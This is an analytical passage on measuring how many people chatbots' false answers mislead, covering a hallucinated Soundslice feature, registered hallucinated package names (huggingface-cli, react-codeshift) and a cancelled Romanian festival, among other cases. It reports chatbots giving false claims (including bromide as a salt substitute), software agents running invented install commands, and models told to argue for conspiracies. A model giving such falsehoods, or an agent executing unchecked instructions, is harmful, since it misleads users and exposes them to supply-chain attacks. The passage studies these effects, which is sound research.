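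The evidence is unusually good. The screenshot shows the conversation, so we don't have to infer that the user saw the false claim or which chatbot made it. Holovaty also got the same false instruction from ChatGPT himself. Soundslice had never advertised the feature, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*, so there was no other obvious source for the claim.

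PC Gamer's *Gaslight-driven development* quotes Holovaty as saying that "around 5-10" images arrived daily for "a month or two", which makes between 150 and 600 uploads. The number of people misled is smaller for two reasons. First, 404 Media wrote that "many" of the uploads were ChatGPT screenshots, which implies that some weren't. Guitarists have swapped ASCII tablature online for decades, and a few would have tried it on Soundslice anyway. Second, users whose first upload failed may have tried again. If we assume that a fifth of the uploads had nothing to do with ChatGPT and that each remaining user tried twice, 60 to 240 people uploaded something because of the false answer.

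Some other users must have created an account, found no way to import tablature, and left without uploading anything. They don't appear in the error logs, but Soundslice could look for them among accounts opened in those months and never used.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people got the instruction, so outsiders can't calculate a rate from the uploads. If 200 people acted on it, it was very persuasive with 2,000 recipients, but nearly everyone ignored it with 200,000. OpenAI could have found the number by searching its logs, which would have provided a rare measurement of how often real users who get a false instruction act on it.

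Holovaty considered posting a disclaimer but built the feature instead, which he estimated took "a few hours", according to PC Gamer. After that, ChatGPT's claim was true and people had an ordinary reason to upload tablature, so the count ended there. The harm was small. Users lost some minutes and perhaps thought less of Soundslice, and Holovaty's main complaint was about this effect on its reputation.

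### An empty package and its dummy

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made components that a single command fetches from a public registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). Chatbots that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) cites a test of 16 models from 2024, in which commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named and open-source models invented 21.7%. This is a security problem because a stranger can register an invented name. It also offers a way to measure the false answer's effect, because registries count downloads, and a package that nobody has announced should otherwise have almost none.

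Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, used this to test whether people followed such recommendations. For *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, he first put 47,803 "how to" questions to four models, which invented packages at rates from 22% (GPT-3.5) to 64.5% (Gemini). He then took 20 questions that had produced an invented package and asked each one 100 times on every model. The repetition rate ranged from 14% to 24%, depending on the model. Repetition matters because a name that a chatbot invents only once will never collect enough downloads to notice.

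In December 2023 Lanyado published an empty package under one of the recurring names, "huggingface-cli". He also published a dummy package that nobody would install on purpose, "blabladsa123", to find out how many downloads came from automatic scanners. He reported that the empty package had more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months.

The dummy package is a placebo item, like the invented claims that researchers use in surveys. It controls for programs that fetch every new package whatever its name, such as security scanners and the servers that keep copies of a registry. Lanyado doesn't give the dummy's download count, but another experiment suggests its likely size. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen says an unwanted npm package normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on the first day and none afterwards. PyPI may well attract more automatic traffic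 than npm, but even ten times as much would explain only about 1,000 of 30,000 downloads. Scanners are therefore unlikely to account for most of them.

The dummy can't control for anything that depends on the name. Nobody guesses "blabladsa123", but "huggingface-cli" is easy to guess because it is the name of a real tool. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, distributes the tool in a package called "huggingface_hub". A programmer who knows the tool and assumes the package has the same name will type the wrong command without help from a chatbot. The background is then well above zero, so downloading the package is a weaker sign of the false answer than it first seems. Chatbots may even have learned the mistake from people who made it earlier.

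The other difficulty is that people copy the command from one another. Lanyado found that several large companies used or recommended the package in their public code. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, a research project at the Chinese company Alibaba, included it by February 2024. Anyone who followed those instructions added a download. These readers belong in the count, as people exposed second-hand, only if the person who wrote the instructions took the command from a chatbot. The download figures would be the same if the writer had guessed the name.

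The experiment may also have caused some of the behaviour it measured. Before December 2023 the command failed with an error message, and a careful programmer would have looked up the right command. Afterwards it succeeded but installed nothing useful, which is much easier to overlook. Some wrong instructions probably went uncorrected and kept generating downloads only because Lanyado had published the package.

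The number of downloads also isn't the number of people who downloaded the package, because many software projects reinstall all their components automatically whenever someone changes the code. One wrong line can therefore produce hundreds of downloads in a month. The total is also in doubt. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives more than 15,000 downloads for December 2023 to March 2024, half of Lanyado's figure, and adds that generated code, bad advice on message boards or user error could each have caused them.

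The 30,000 downloads might represent between 300 and 12,000 misled people. This range assumes, for illustration, that individuals typed the command for 10% to 60% of the downloads, that they typed it 1.2 to 2 times each on average, and that a chatbot caused 20% to 80% of these people's mistakes. Starting from 15,000 downloads would halve both ends of the range.

A better placebo would have narrowed this range. Lanyado could have published several empty packages with names that were as easy to guess as "huggingface-cli" but that chatbots did not recommend. Downloads of those packages would have measured human guessing as well as scanning. He could also have looked at the timing of downloads, since automatic reinstallation tends to produce bursts and people working by hand mostly download during office hours.

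Researchers can easily misjudge whether a thing exists. The first three versions of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, for example, treated the import names of real packages as package names. (Python programmers often install a package under one name and refer to it in their code by another.) With a corrected method, the study found 104 invented names that all five of its newer models produced. It also found that about 1% of invented names were registered within six months. The rate was the same for names that had leaked in a public list as for names that nobody had published, so publicity doesn't seem to have prompted the registrations. But people also come up with sensible names by themselves, so we can't tell how many of the registrations had anything to do with chatbots without knowing the rate for equally plausible names that no model had produced.

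### Downloads with no believer

Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, had been searching public code for packages that appeared in instructions but did not exist. One was "react-codeshift", which blends the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. On 14 January 2026 he registered the name on npm with an empty package. By then 237 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, contained an instruction to run react-codeshift.

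He traced all 237 to one source, a batch of 47 AI-written "skills" that someone had added to a project in October 2025. A skill is a text file that tells a software agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks) how to do a particular job. About 100 of the 237 were direct copies of the original project, one user had put the file into more than 30 projects, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. So 237 is the number of places where a single error had been copied, and a web search for a chatbot's false claim can mislead in the same way.

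The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal, and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five. Eriksen's control is the expected pattern over time, in which downloads of an unwanted package should drop to zero after the first day. He attributes the 12 excess downloads to software agents following the skill files. That is plausible, since the files are written for agents, but the download counts don't show who ran the command, and curious programmers could have contributed a few.

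If he is right, an agent read a false instruction and carried it out, perhaps after a person clicked to approve it, and nobody needed to believe anything. Such actions may matter for risk, but they don't belong in an estimate of how many people a falsehood misled. They also complicate any repeat of Lanyado's experiment. In early 2024 it was reasonable to assume that a person was involved in most of the non-automatic downloads, but by 2026 an investigator would have to separate agents from people before concluding anything about belief.

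### The festival at Jurilovca

Jurilovca, a fishing village on the edge of the Danube Delta in Romania, is known for a festival of *borș lipovenesc*, the fish soup of the local Lipovan community. The festival began in 2009 as a party for 200 people, and by 2023 the cooks were making 50,000 portions in 55 cauldrons (Népszava, *Bekamuzott a ChatGPT egy halászléfesztivált Dobrudzsában, tömegek utaztak oda hiába*, 2026). The village cancelled it in 2025 to save money, according to the Romanian news agency Agerpres (2026), and did not hold it in 2026 either. More than ten coaches and many private cars still arrived for it on the weekend of 5 and 6 September 2026.

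The mayor, Eugen Ion, asked visitors where they had got the idea. Some had seen it on social media, and others had asked ChatGPT, which told them the festival was on. The town hall then asked ChatGPT and received the same answer, with the dates 4 and 5 September, according to *Sute de turiști, induși în eroare de AI* (Sîrbu, 2026). Several headlines attributed the crowd to ChatGPT.

Reports differ on the size of the crowd. *Pitali smo ChatGPT, rekao je da se održava* (Milutinović, 2026), on a Serbian news site, reports more than 100 tourists. Sîrbu and Antena 3 CNN's *Sute de turiști s-au dus în weekend la un festival* (2026) report hundreds. Europa FM's *Tulcea* (2026), citing a local outlet, reports thousands, as does the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania*, a summary that an AI wrote for a database of AI incidents. That summary also blames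 "other AI systems", although the mayor had named only ChatGPT.

The number of coaches helps check the crowd estimates. Digi24's *Primarul din Jurilovca explică ce a făcut când s-a trezit cu turiștii* (2026) reports between 10 and 15 coaches. With 30 to 50 passengers in each, they brought 300 to 750 people, which fits "hundreds" best. "More than 100" is true but much too low. A total of 2,000 would require at least another 1,250 people to have come by car, or more than 400 cars with three people in each. That isn't impossible, but some of the people in Jurilovca on a fine September weekend had presumably come to see the delta.

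Arriving in Jurilovca and asking for the festival shows that a visitor believed a false claim, but not where the belief came from. It could have come from ChatGPT or from travel agencies, which had been advertising trips to the festival on social media since the beginning of the summer, with dates ranging from late August to mid-September. None of the agencies had checked with the town hall, according to a post by the mayor quoted in *Peste 10 autocare pline turiști au ajuns la un festival* (Brumă, 2026). When the village found the advertisements and objected, some agencies apologised, some quietly dropped the trip, and some replied that the festival must be happening because it was on the internet.

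Most visitors probably saw the advertisement before ChatGPT's answer. Antena 3 CNN says the false report appeared on social media and ChatGPT later confirmed it. But that confirmation was still a full cause of the trip for any family that saw a poster, asked ChatGPT to make sure, and would have stayed home if it had given the right answer. It had no effect on families that had already paid and would have gone anyway.

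Nobody recorded how many visitors were of each kind, so the example below uses invented figures for a crowd of 600, only to show how the arithmetic works.

| Visitors | Assumed number | Would have come if ChatGPT had answered correctly | Would have come if no agency had advertised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw an advertisement, never asked ChatGPT | 400 | Yes | No |
| Saw an advertisement, asked, would have heeded a "no" | 80 | No | No |
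| Saw an advertisement, asked, would have gone regardless | 70 | Yes | No |
| Remembered the festival, asked only ChatGPT | 50 | No | Yes |

On these assumptions, ChatGPT's false answer accounts for 130 visitors and the agencies' advertisements for 550. These add up to 680, though only 600 people came, because both figures include the 80 people who would not have come without both the answer and the advertisements. A headline that attributed all 600 visitors to ChatGPT would overstate its effect more than fourfold.

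The choice of comparison matters much more here than it did for the second-hand readers of Grok's list, because these people asked the chatbot a direct question before making a journey. The false answer brought 130 people to Jurilovca compared with a correct answer, but it may have brought far fewer compared with a reply that ChatGPT had no reliable information, since some of the 80 would have trusted the poster and gone.

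The table also treats the two sources as independent, and they may not have been. According to Népszava, the agencies' advertisements probably misled ChatGPT, which can search the web. If so, the last group would not have come without the agencies either, and the agencies' total rises to 600. Chatbots may also have influenced the agencies. The same article reports that some agencies cited artificial intelligence as well as the internet when they insisted that the festival would take place. An organiser who relies on a chatbot can fill a coach with fifty people who never used the chatbot themselves. All fifty would belong in the first row of the table, and the "Yes" beside them would be wrong.

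The dates might have helped to separate the sources. When the town hall asked ChatGPT, it gave the dates as 4 and 5 September, a Friday and Saturday. Families arriving on the Friday looking for soup would have been strong evidence for ChatGPT's influence, since an agency selling day trips would be unlikely to pick a working day. The reports mention coaches from Saturday morning onwards but nothing about Friday. This is only weak evidence against ChatGPT's influence, because most people who read "4–5 September" would choose the Saturday anyway. It isn't clear where ChatGPT got the dates. Europa FM describes them as those of the 2025 festival, but Agerpres and Adevărul's *Peste 10 autocare cu turiști au ajuns la Jurilovca pentru un festival* (2026) both report that the village suspended the festival in 2025.

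An interviewer in the coach park could have learned much more by asking each visitor when they had booked and when they had consulted ChatGPT. An answer that came after the booking can't have caused it, and could at most have stopped the visitor from cancelling. According to Digi24, the tourists stayed in Jurilovca for the day even without a festival, so counting the whole cost of each trip as a loss would overstate the harm.

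### Hot springs and imaginary books

Weldborough, a hamlet in north-east Tasmania, had none of the competing sources that make Jurilovca hard to interpret. A tour company used AI to produce an article for its website that recommended the Weldborough hot springs, which do not exist. Kristy Probert, who runs the local hotel, told CNN in January 2026 that she was getting about five calls a day about the springs and two or three people a day were turning up in person. The springs never existed, so they had no usual visitors and the background count is zero. Probert's figures still leave out visitors who looked for the springs and drove away without asking at the hotel.

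These tourists had read a web page, and many probably had no idea that an AI had written it. They belong in an estimate of the effects of AI-written falsehoods, but they belong in an estimate of the effects of chatbots' false answers only if a chatbot had passed the recommendation on. The hotel can't tell them apart from tourists who were misled by a chatbot, and a publican answering her fifth call of the day can't be expected to ask callers where they got the recommendation.

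Librarians face the same problem with requests for invented books and articles. Some requests come from people who asked a chatbot for sources, and others come from people who saw the titles in print. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times published a summer reading list, written with the help of AI, in which ten of the fifteen books did not exist, and readers went looking for them. Librarians may be able to tell the source from the title. A request for one of those ten books almost certainly comes from the list or a copy of it, while a request for an unfamiliar journal article could come from any chatbot.

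Unlike a missing festival, a missing book has a background rate of requests, because readers have always garbled titles and misremembered authors. A library could estimate that rate from the requests its staff could not match before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia estimated for Scientific American in 2025 that AI had generated about 15% of emailed reference questions, but only some of those questions contain invented sources, so a library would need to count those separately. It is much harder for an archive to establish that a single letter or photograph never existed than for a library to check a catalogue of published books.

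Some of these requests, like the enquiries to Steve Simon's office about Grok's list, come from doubters, such as a student checking whether a reference is real.

### Two people who relied on a chatbot

In two cases, outsiders examined in detail how one person relied on a chatbot. The first is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. But Air Canada did not give the reduction after a journey, as a page linked from the chatbot's answer explained. Moffatt bought the tickets, flew and applied for the refund, which Air Canada refused.

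Most steps from the answer to the harm are on record here. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, the tickets showed when he bought them, and his refund application followed the chatbot's instructions. The tribunal accepted that he had relied on the answer and would not have flown at the last minute had he known he would pay full fare. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, based on the difference between the full and reduced fares. That basis fits a comparison with what would have happened if the chatbot had answered correctly, because a passenger who knew the rule could have asked for the reduction before travelling.

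We can't tell from the decision how many other passengers got the same answer. Air Canada could have found out, because it had both the chatbot's logs and the refund applications. Applying for the bereavement reduction after a flight is a fairly good sign that a passenger believed the chatbot's false answer. Some passengers would apply anyway, because other companies allow it or because they hope it will work, but the airline could have compared applicants who had used the chatbot with those who had not.

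*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the second case, a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history. For three months he had been seasoning his food with sodium bromide, which he had bought online, instead of table salt (sodium chloride). His blood bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

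Eating sodium bromide is strong evidence that someone acted on a false answer, because it now has few other likely explanations. Bromide poisoning was common when sedatives contained bromide, but those medicines left the American market decades ago, and a doctor today may never see a case. The man said he had made the substitution after consulting ChatGPT, but the link to the chatbot is weaker than in Moffatt's case because the doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

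ChatGPT also became involved late, as it did in Jurilovca. The man had already read about the dangers of salt and decided to remove chloride from his diet, and ChatGPT seems to have supplied the substitute. Without it he might have given up, found something harmless, or come across bromide in a chemistry text that listed it as a replacement for some industrial purpose. The first two are much more likely than the third, so it's reasonable to think the chatbot's answer was a cause of the poisoning. We can't estimate a rate from one case, but it does give hospitals and poison centres something specific to look for. Bromide poisoning is so rare that even a handful of further cases would be noticeable.

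### What leaves no trace

All these cases came to light because someone acted on a false answer and another person saw the action fail. In one, a coach stopped in a village square. In another, a file failed to load on a site small enough for the founder to read the error logs himself. A false answer that leads to no visible failure goes unnoticed, however many people believe it. The known cases therefore heavily overrepresent absurd and easily disproved claims, and nobody should apply their average to chatbots' mistakes in general.

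Grok's false ballot deadlines show how little this method can reveal about the effects of a political falsehood. The best evidence would be someone repeating the list, since anyone who named exactly those nine states had almost certainly seen Grok's answer or a copy of it. But repeating the claim doesn't prove that they believed it. Actions that would matter more, such as giving money to a campaign or telling a friend that the Democrats had missed their chance, are hard to attribute to Grok's answer because millions of people did them that summer for other reasons.

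Finding no telltale actions can be informative only if we know roughly how often believers act. Suppose an election office searches its records and finds no caller who thought the deadline had passed. By the rule of three, the expected number of recorded calls was probably below three. If one believer in 200 would call the office, and staff record half of those calls, there were probably fewer than 1,200 believers in the area. If only one in 5,000 would call, the limit rises to 30,000. The higher limit is more realistic, because most people who believe a deadline has passed have no reason to call anyone about it.

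Inaction is the most serious gap, because it is often where the harm would be. A patient who reads that a symptom is harmless doesn't make an appointment, and a supporter who thinks the nominee can't appear on the ballot doesn't volunteer. No log records either omission. At best, such omissions show up as a slight fall in some total, which only a comparison with similar people who did not see the claim could reveal. In official records, a voter who stayed home because a chatbot gave the wrong registration deadline is indistinguishable from the tens of millions of Americans who did not vote for other reasons.

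## Experiments on how much one false answer changes belief

An experiment can supply the comparison that records of behaviour lack. Researchers show the false answer to a random half of a new group of people, show the other half something else, and compare what the two halves believe afterwards. Because the split is random, partisans, heavy X users and people who already believed the claim turn up about equally often in both halves. A difference too large to be luck must come from the answer. This difference estimates the effect per exposure, which cannot be worked out from view counts or telltale actions.

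### Replaying the answer

Participants should see the claim the way the real audience saw it. Most readers of Grok's list saw it second-hand, so researchers would put the screenshot, with its caption and replies, among other posts in a mock social media feed. To reproduce what subscribers saw when they asked Grok themselves, researchers would build a mock chat window where participants type a question about ballot deadlines and get the original answer, including its disclaimer. Retyping the list as a plain statement would be easier, but it would remove the details that lead people to trust or distrust the claim.

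*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large randomised experiment with Americans, found that links and citations raised trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented. Grok cited an X post for its list, so the replay should show that citation if users saw it. Grok's answer also circulated in a serious version and a joking one, so researchers would need to test both.

After reading, participants say whether the Democrats can still put a new candidate on their state's ballot, and whether they would donate, volunteer or pass the news on. The belief question needs a "don't know" option, since few people have an opinion about filing deadlines. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice are less willing to say they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they are rewarded for accuracy. A false answer may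 therefore work mainly by giving a wrong belief to people who would otherwise have said "don't know". If the question forces everyone to choose yes or no, many who don't know will guess wrong even without seeing the chatbot's answer, and the effect will look smaller than it is.

Asking participants what the answer said also helps, because some may have misread it. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 Americans rated claims before and after reading an AI's response. In 19.3% of cases, people moved away from the AI's actual position. Only 12.2% of cases were moves away from the position participants thought the AI had taken, so misreading probably explains more than a third of the apparent backlash.

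The researchers then wait, perhaps two weeks, and ask the same questions again. They tell everyone the truth only afterward, because doing so earlier would spoil the second measurement. This means some participants believe something false during the wait, which is hard to justify if a real deadline falls within that time.

Showing people Grok's list today would reveal little, because people now know that Harris was on the ballot. To test the list itself, researchers would have had to start within days of 21 July 2024. They could instead test a similar claim, such as a false filing deadline in an obscure contest, which would keep the form of the answer but not the excitement of that week.

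### The formula and the comparison group

For a belief that people either hold or don't, the effect is a subtraction:

E = P₁ − P₀

P₁ is the share of people who hold the false belief after seeing the false answer, and P₀ is the share in the comparison group. The 95% interval is

E ± 1.96 × √( P₁(1 − P₁)/n₁ + P₀(1 − P₀)/n₀ )

where n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the two groups. If 30% of 1,000 people believe the claim after seeing the answer and 8% of another 1,000 believe it anyway, the effect is 22 percentage points, with an interval from about 19 to 25.

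Detecting small effects takes far more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 6% and 4%, the invented figures used earlier for Grok's list, researchers would need about 1,860 people in each group. With 200 in each, the smallest effect they could detect that reliably is about six points, so they would probably miss the two-point difference and might wrongly report that the answer was harmless.

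The effect also depends on what the comparison group sees. The shares below are assumed. In every row, 30% of people believe the claim after seeing Grok's answer.

| The comparison group sees | Share who believe the claim | Effect | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated answer | 8% | 22 points | The false answer against silence |
| The correct dates | 3% | 27 points | The false answer against a chatbot that got it right |
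| A link to CanIVote.org | 6% | 24 points | The false answer against a referral |
| The same nine states in a post that doesn't mention Grok | 24% | 6 points | What the chatbot's name added |

The first row applies to people who got the claim second-hand, and the second applies to subscribers who asked Grok. The last row would help if it turned out that the pundit Evan Kilgore had compiled the list himself before Grok repeated it.

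### The AI Security Institute's survey and trials

Chatbot use can also be compared with ordinary web search. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute did this in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), the most reassuring study so far.

They began with a survey of 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the British general election of 4 July 2024. About 1,000 of them used chatbots, and 32% of these users had asked one about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks, which gives the figure of 13% of eligible voters. But when the survey asked which sources people had used to find out about the same subjects, only 9% ticked chatbots, against 54% for television and 29% for internet search. The two questions differ mainly in wording, so the gap between 13% and 9% is a fair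 measure of how uncertain such figures are. Both questions also covered current affairs in general, so neither measures how many people consulted a chatbot about their vote.

Of those who had used chatbots for politics, 87% thought the answers were accurate. This is poor evidence of accuracy, because someone who believed a false answer would also have called it accurate. Sixty percent felt that the chatbot had not influenced whether they would vote, and most of the rest said it had encouraged them to vote.

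The institute then ran randomised trials with 2,858 other people. In the main trial, 1,147 participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. They researched two of these topics, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. 584 participants used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) for their research, and 563 used a search engine. On a seven-point scale, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 in the chatbot group and agreement with false ones fell by 0.18. The search group showed a rise of 0.08 and a fall of 0.10. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, about two minutes less than search engine users.

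In further trials with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to argue for one side or to support whatever the user already thought. They found no difference from the ordinary version. AISI concluded that fears about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated".

The paper's title claims equivalence, but failing to find a difference is not enough to establish equivalence. To show that two methods are equivalent, researchers first choose a range of differences too small to matter. The usual rule is to accept equivalence if the whole interval for the measured difference lies inside that range, reject it if the whole interval lies outside, and otherwise leave the question undecided.

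Luettgau and colleagues had set the equivalence band at −0.05 to 0.05. They estimated the difference at 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. These numbers are on the scale of their statistical model, not in points on the questionnaire. The interval extends beyond the band at both ends, so the result is undecided. They count the fact that the interval "fully encloses" the band in favour of equivalence, but the rule requires the band to enclose the interval.

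The interval is fairly wide. Researching a topic improved people's beliefs by 0.26 on the same scale, averaged over both groups, so the interval is consistent with chatbots having taught people anywhere from about 30% less than search engines did to about two-thirds more. The researchers did not formally calculate how many participants they needed. Since an interval narrows with the square root of the sample size, fitting it inside the band would have taken roughly 5,500 participants if the estimate had been exactly zero, and 15,000 if it had stayed at 0.02. Still, the trial makes it unlikely that people who switch from search engines to chatbots end up much worse informed on topics like these.

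Even a difference of exactly zero would be weak evidence about the effect of one false answer, because both tools in the trial give mostly correct information. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's answers are right and each adds 3 points to a person's score on a knowledge test, while the other 5% are wrong and each takes off 10. The average gain is 2.35 points per answer. If each wrong answer took off twice as much, 20 points, the average gain would fall only to 1.85.

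The topics also made it easier for the chatbots to be accurate. People have written about immigration and climate change for decades, so a language model has plenty of accurate text to learn from. Grok's users, by contrast, were asking about the consequences of something that had happened that day.

### When the AI argues for a falsehood

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against it. The four experiments had 3,996 participants in all. In the first, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and standard GPT-4o raised it by 11.9. When the researchers told the model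 to use only accurate arguments, belief still rose by 4.6 points, partly because selectively chosen facts can mislead.

An average rise of 13.6 points doesn't show how many people came to believe the theory, because the average would be the same if everyone became slightly less sceptical or if about one person in seven went from complete disbelief to complete belief. The distribution of individual changes is more useful for counting misled people. In the first experiment, only 7% of those who heard the case for a theory moved 40 points or more towards it. Researchers running a replay should therefore include a yes-or-no question or decide beforehand which point on the scale counts as believing.

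The effect also varied between models. In the fourth experiment, belief rose by 23.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 20.9 with Grok 4 and 16.1 with Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by 14.0 points with GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions. An estimate based on a study of GPT-4o could therefore be wrong by a factor of two for a newer model, or even have the wrong sign. A replay avoids this problem because participants read the original answer.

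The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 issues. The models made 466,769 claims that a fact-checker could test, and 19% were inaccurate. The share was about 30% in the most persuasive set-ups.

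The extra falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the ones that made the most claims also made more mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information and found it no more persuasive than before. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test. The safest reading is that people talking with an AI respond to false claims about as readily as to true ones.

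All of these models were trying to persuade, and they had several minutes to do it. The models in the conspiracy experiments made about 35 claims per conversation. Grok's answer made one claim about nine states, and most people saw it as an image, so they couldn't argue with Grok about it. Its effect should therefore be smaller. In the *Science* study, conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, which implies that the message had an effect of about seven points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also supports expecting a smaller effect, since an AI lost its advantage over human persuaders when the researchers limited how much it could write.

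But people may accept a short answer to a factual question without any persuasion. Someone who asks for a filing deadline usually has no other date in mind, so they have less reason to resist the answer than someone who already holds a view on immigration has to resist an argument against it.

### People who can't tell that the answer is wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues tested something closer to this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). They wrote 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. Students in a preliminary test got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants answered all 30 questions and then discussed five of them with a language model, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned to it.

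Among participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a record of wrong answers persuaded them 21% of the time, and one with a perfect record 67%. Among those who never learned the correct answers, the inaccurate assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. Most people who ask a chatbot about election rules don't learn the correct answer either, at least until they try to vote. The audience for Grok's list was better off, because officials began contradicting it the same day.

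The 48% is not the effect of one exposure, because the experiments had no group that reconsidered its answers without advice, and some people would have changed an answer that was close to a guess anyway. Jones and colleagues also found that conversation persuaded people much more than a one-line hint giving the assistant's answer, which is another reason to expect a smaller effect from a screenshot.

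The style of an answer also makes some difference. Wu and colleagues varied how many facts, figures and citations an AI's response contained and how confident it sounded. Detailed responses in a neutral tone, with neither "might" nor "without a doubt", changed beliefs most. The AI was always right in their factual task, so this is only indirect evidence about false answers. If the result also holds for false answers, Grok's flat statement that the deadline "has passed" had the more persuasive tone but little supporting detail.

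Outside the laboratory, people can check what a chatbot tells them. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Eighty-two people consulted ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. There was no detectable difference in how often participants checked right and wrong answers.

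People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. But the researchers measured trust at the end, so catching the chatbot in a mistake may already have lowered some people's trust. A warm tone, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!", roughly doubled the odds that a participant agreed with a wrong answer.

Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites didn't make participants more accurate. That result may not apply to ballot deadlines, because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which websites contradict one another. For example, one question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers accepted only France in 2009, but many sources give Estonia in 2000. A voter who checks a deadline on the state's own website will normally find one clear date.

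An experiment that replays a false answer to participants should let them look things up and record whether they do. If researchers forbid it, they measure only the effect on people who don't check. Suppose the false answer misleads 40% of people who don't check and 5% of those who do. If a third of people don't check, the answer misleads about 17% of people overall, but a study without web access would report 40%.

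### How long a changed belief lasts

Persistence is the later effect divided by the first one. If the 22-point effect in the example has shrunk to 9 points after two weeks, persistence is 41%. Researchers have to question the comparison group again too, because news reports can change its beliefs in the meantime. They also have to check that people didn't drop out of one group more than the other.

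Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some of their participants a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. A single follow-up doesn't show how the effect faded during that month. If it shrank by the same percentage each day, about 60% was left after 15 days, which is the time between Grok's answer and the secretaries' letter of 5 August. If most of the decline came in the first few days, only about 40% was left by then.

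Those were political opinions, which events seldom refute. A false belief about a ballot deadline should disappear faster, so it makes sense to measure it several times in quick succession, around the events that refute it. Ash, Galletta and Opocher did something similar with BallotBot, a chatbot based on California's official voter guide. They randomly gave voters either the chatbot or an ordinary digital guide, then surveyed them in three waves around the November 2024 election.

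### From participants to the real audience

Participants in these studies have to pay attention. Yazan and colleagues disabled the next-page button for ten seconds and then asked which answer the chatbot had given. An effect measured this way applies to people who read the claim, so an investigator should multiply it by the number of readers, not the number of people who had the post on their screens. In the earlier example, 430,000 people read the claim and 1.1 million had the post on their screens, so using the larger number would overstate the number of misled people by a factor of two and a half.

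In a mock feed, participants can scroll past the post without reading it. If 40% of them read it and the effect on readers is 22 points, the average effect over all participants is about 9 points. To estimate the total effect on a real audience, this average should be multiplied by the number of people shown the post. Multiplying it by the smaller number who read the post would correct for inattention twice.

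Most participants also came from paid online panels. They knew they were in a study, and Jones and colleagues' consent form warned of some deception. Any wariness this caused probably lowers the effect, while an unfamiliar topic and the lack of friends to ask may raise it.

The results also depend on who takes part. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI changed their beliefs more, in either direction, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. An investigator can partly correct for this by estimating the effect separately for different kinds of people and weighting each estimate by that group's share of the real audience. If the effect is 30 points among people who welcome the claim and 10 among everyone else, a sample split equally between them gives an average of 20 points, but the average for an audience in which 80% welcome the claim is 26.

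Researchers often choose striking examples, which makes the average effect look larger than it is. In a University of California San Diego study, 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. According to the university's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 84% of those who read a summary said they would buy the product, against 52% of those who read the original. But the researchers had picked summaries that changed the tone of the review drastically, and only 26.5% of summaries changed the tone at all. If the others had no effect, summaries would raise the figure by at most 8 or 9 points on average, not 32.

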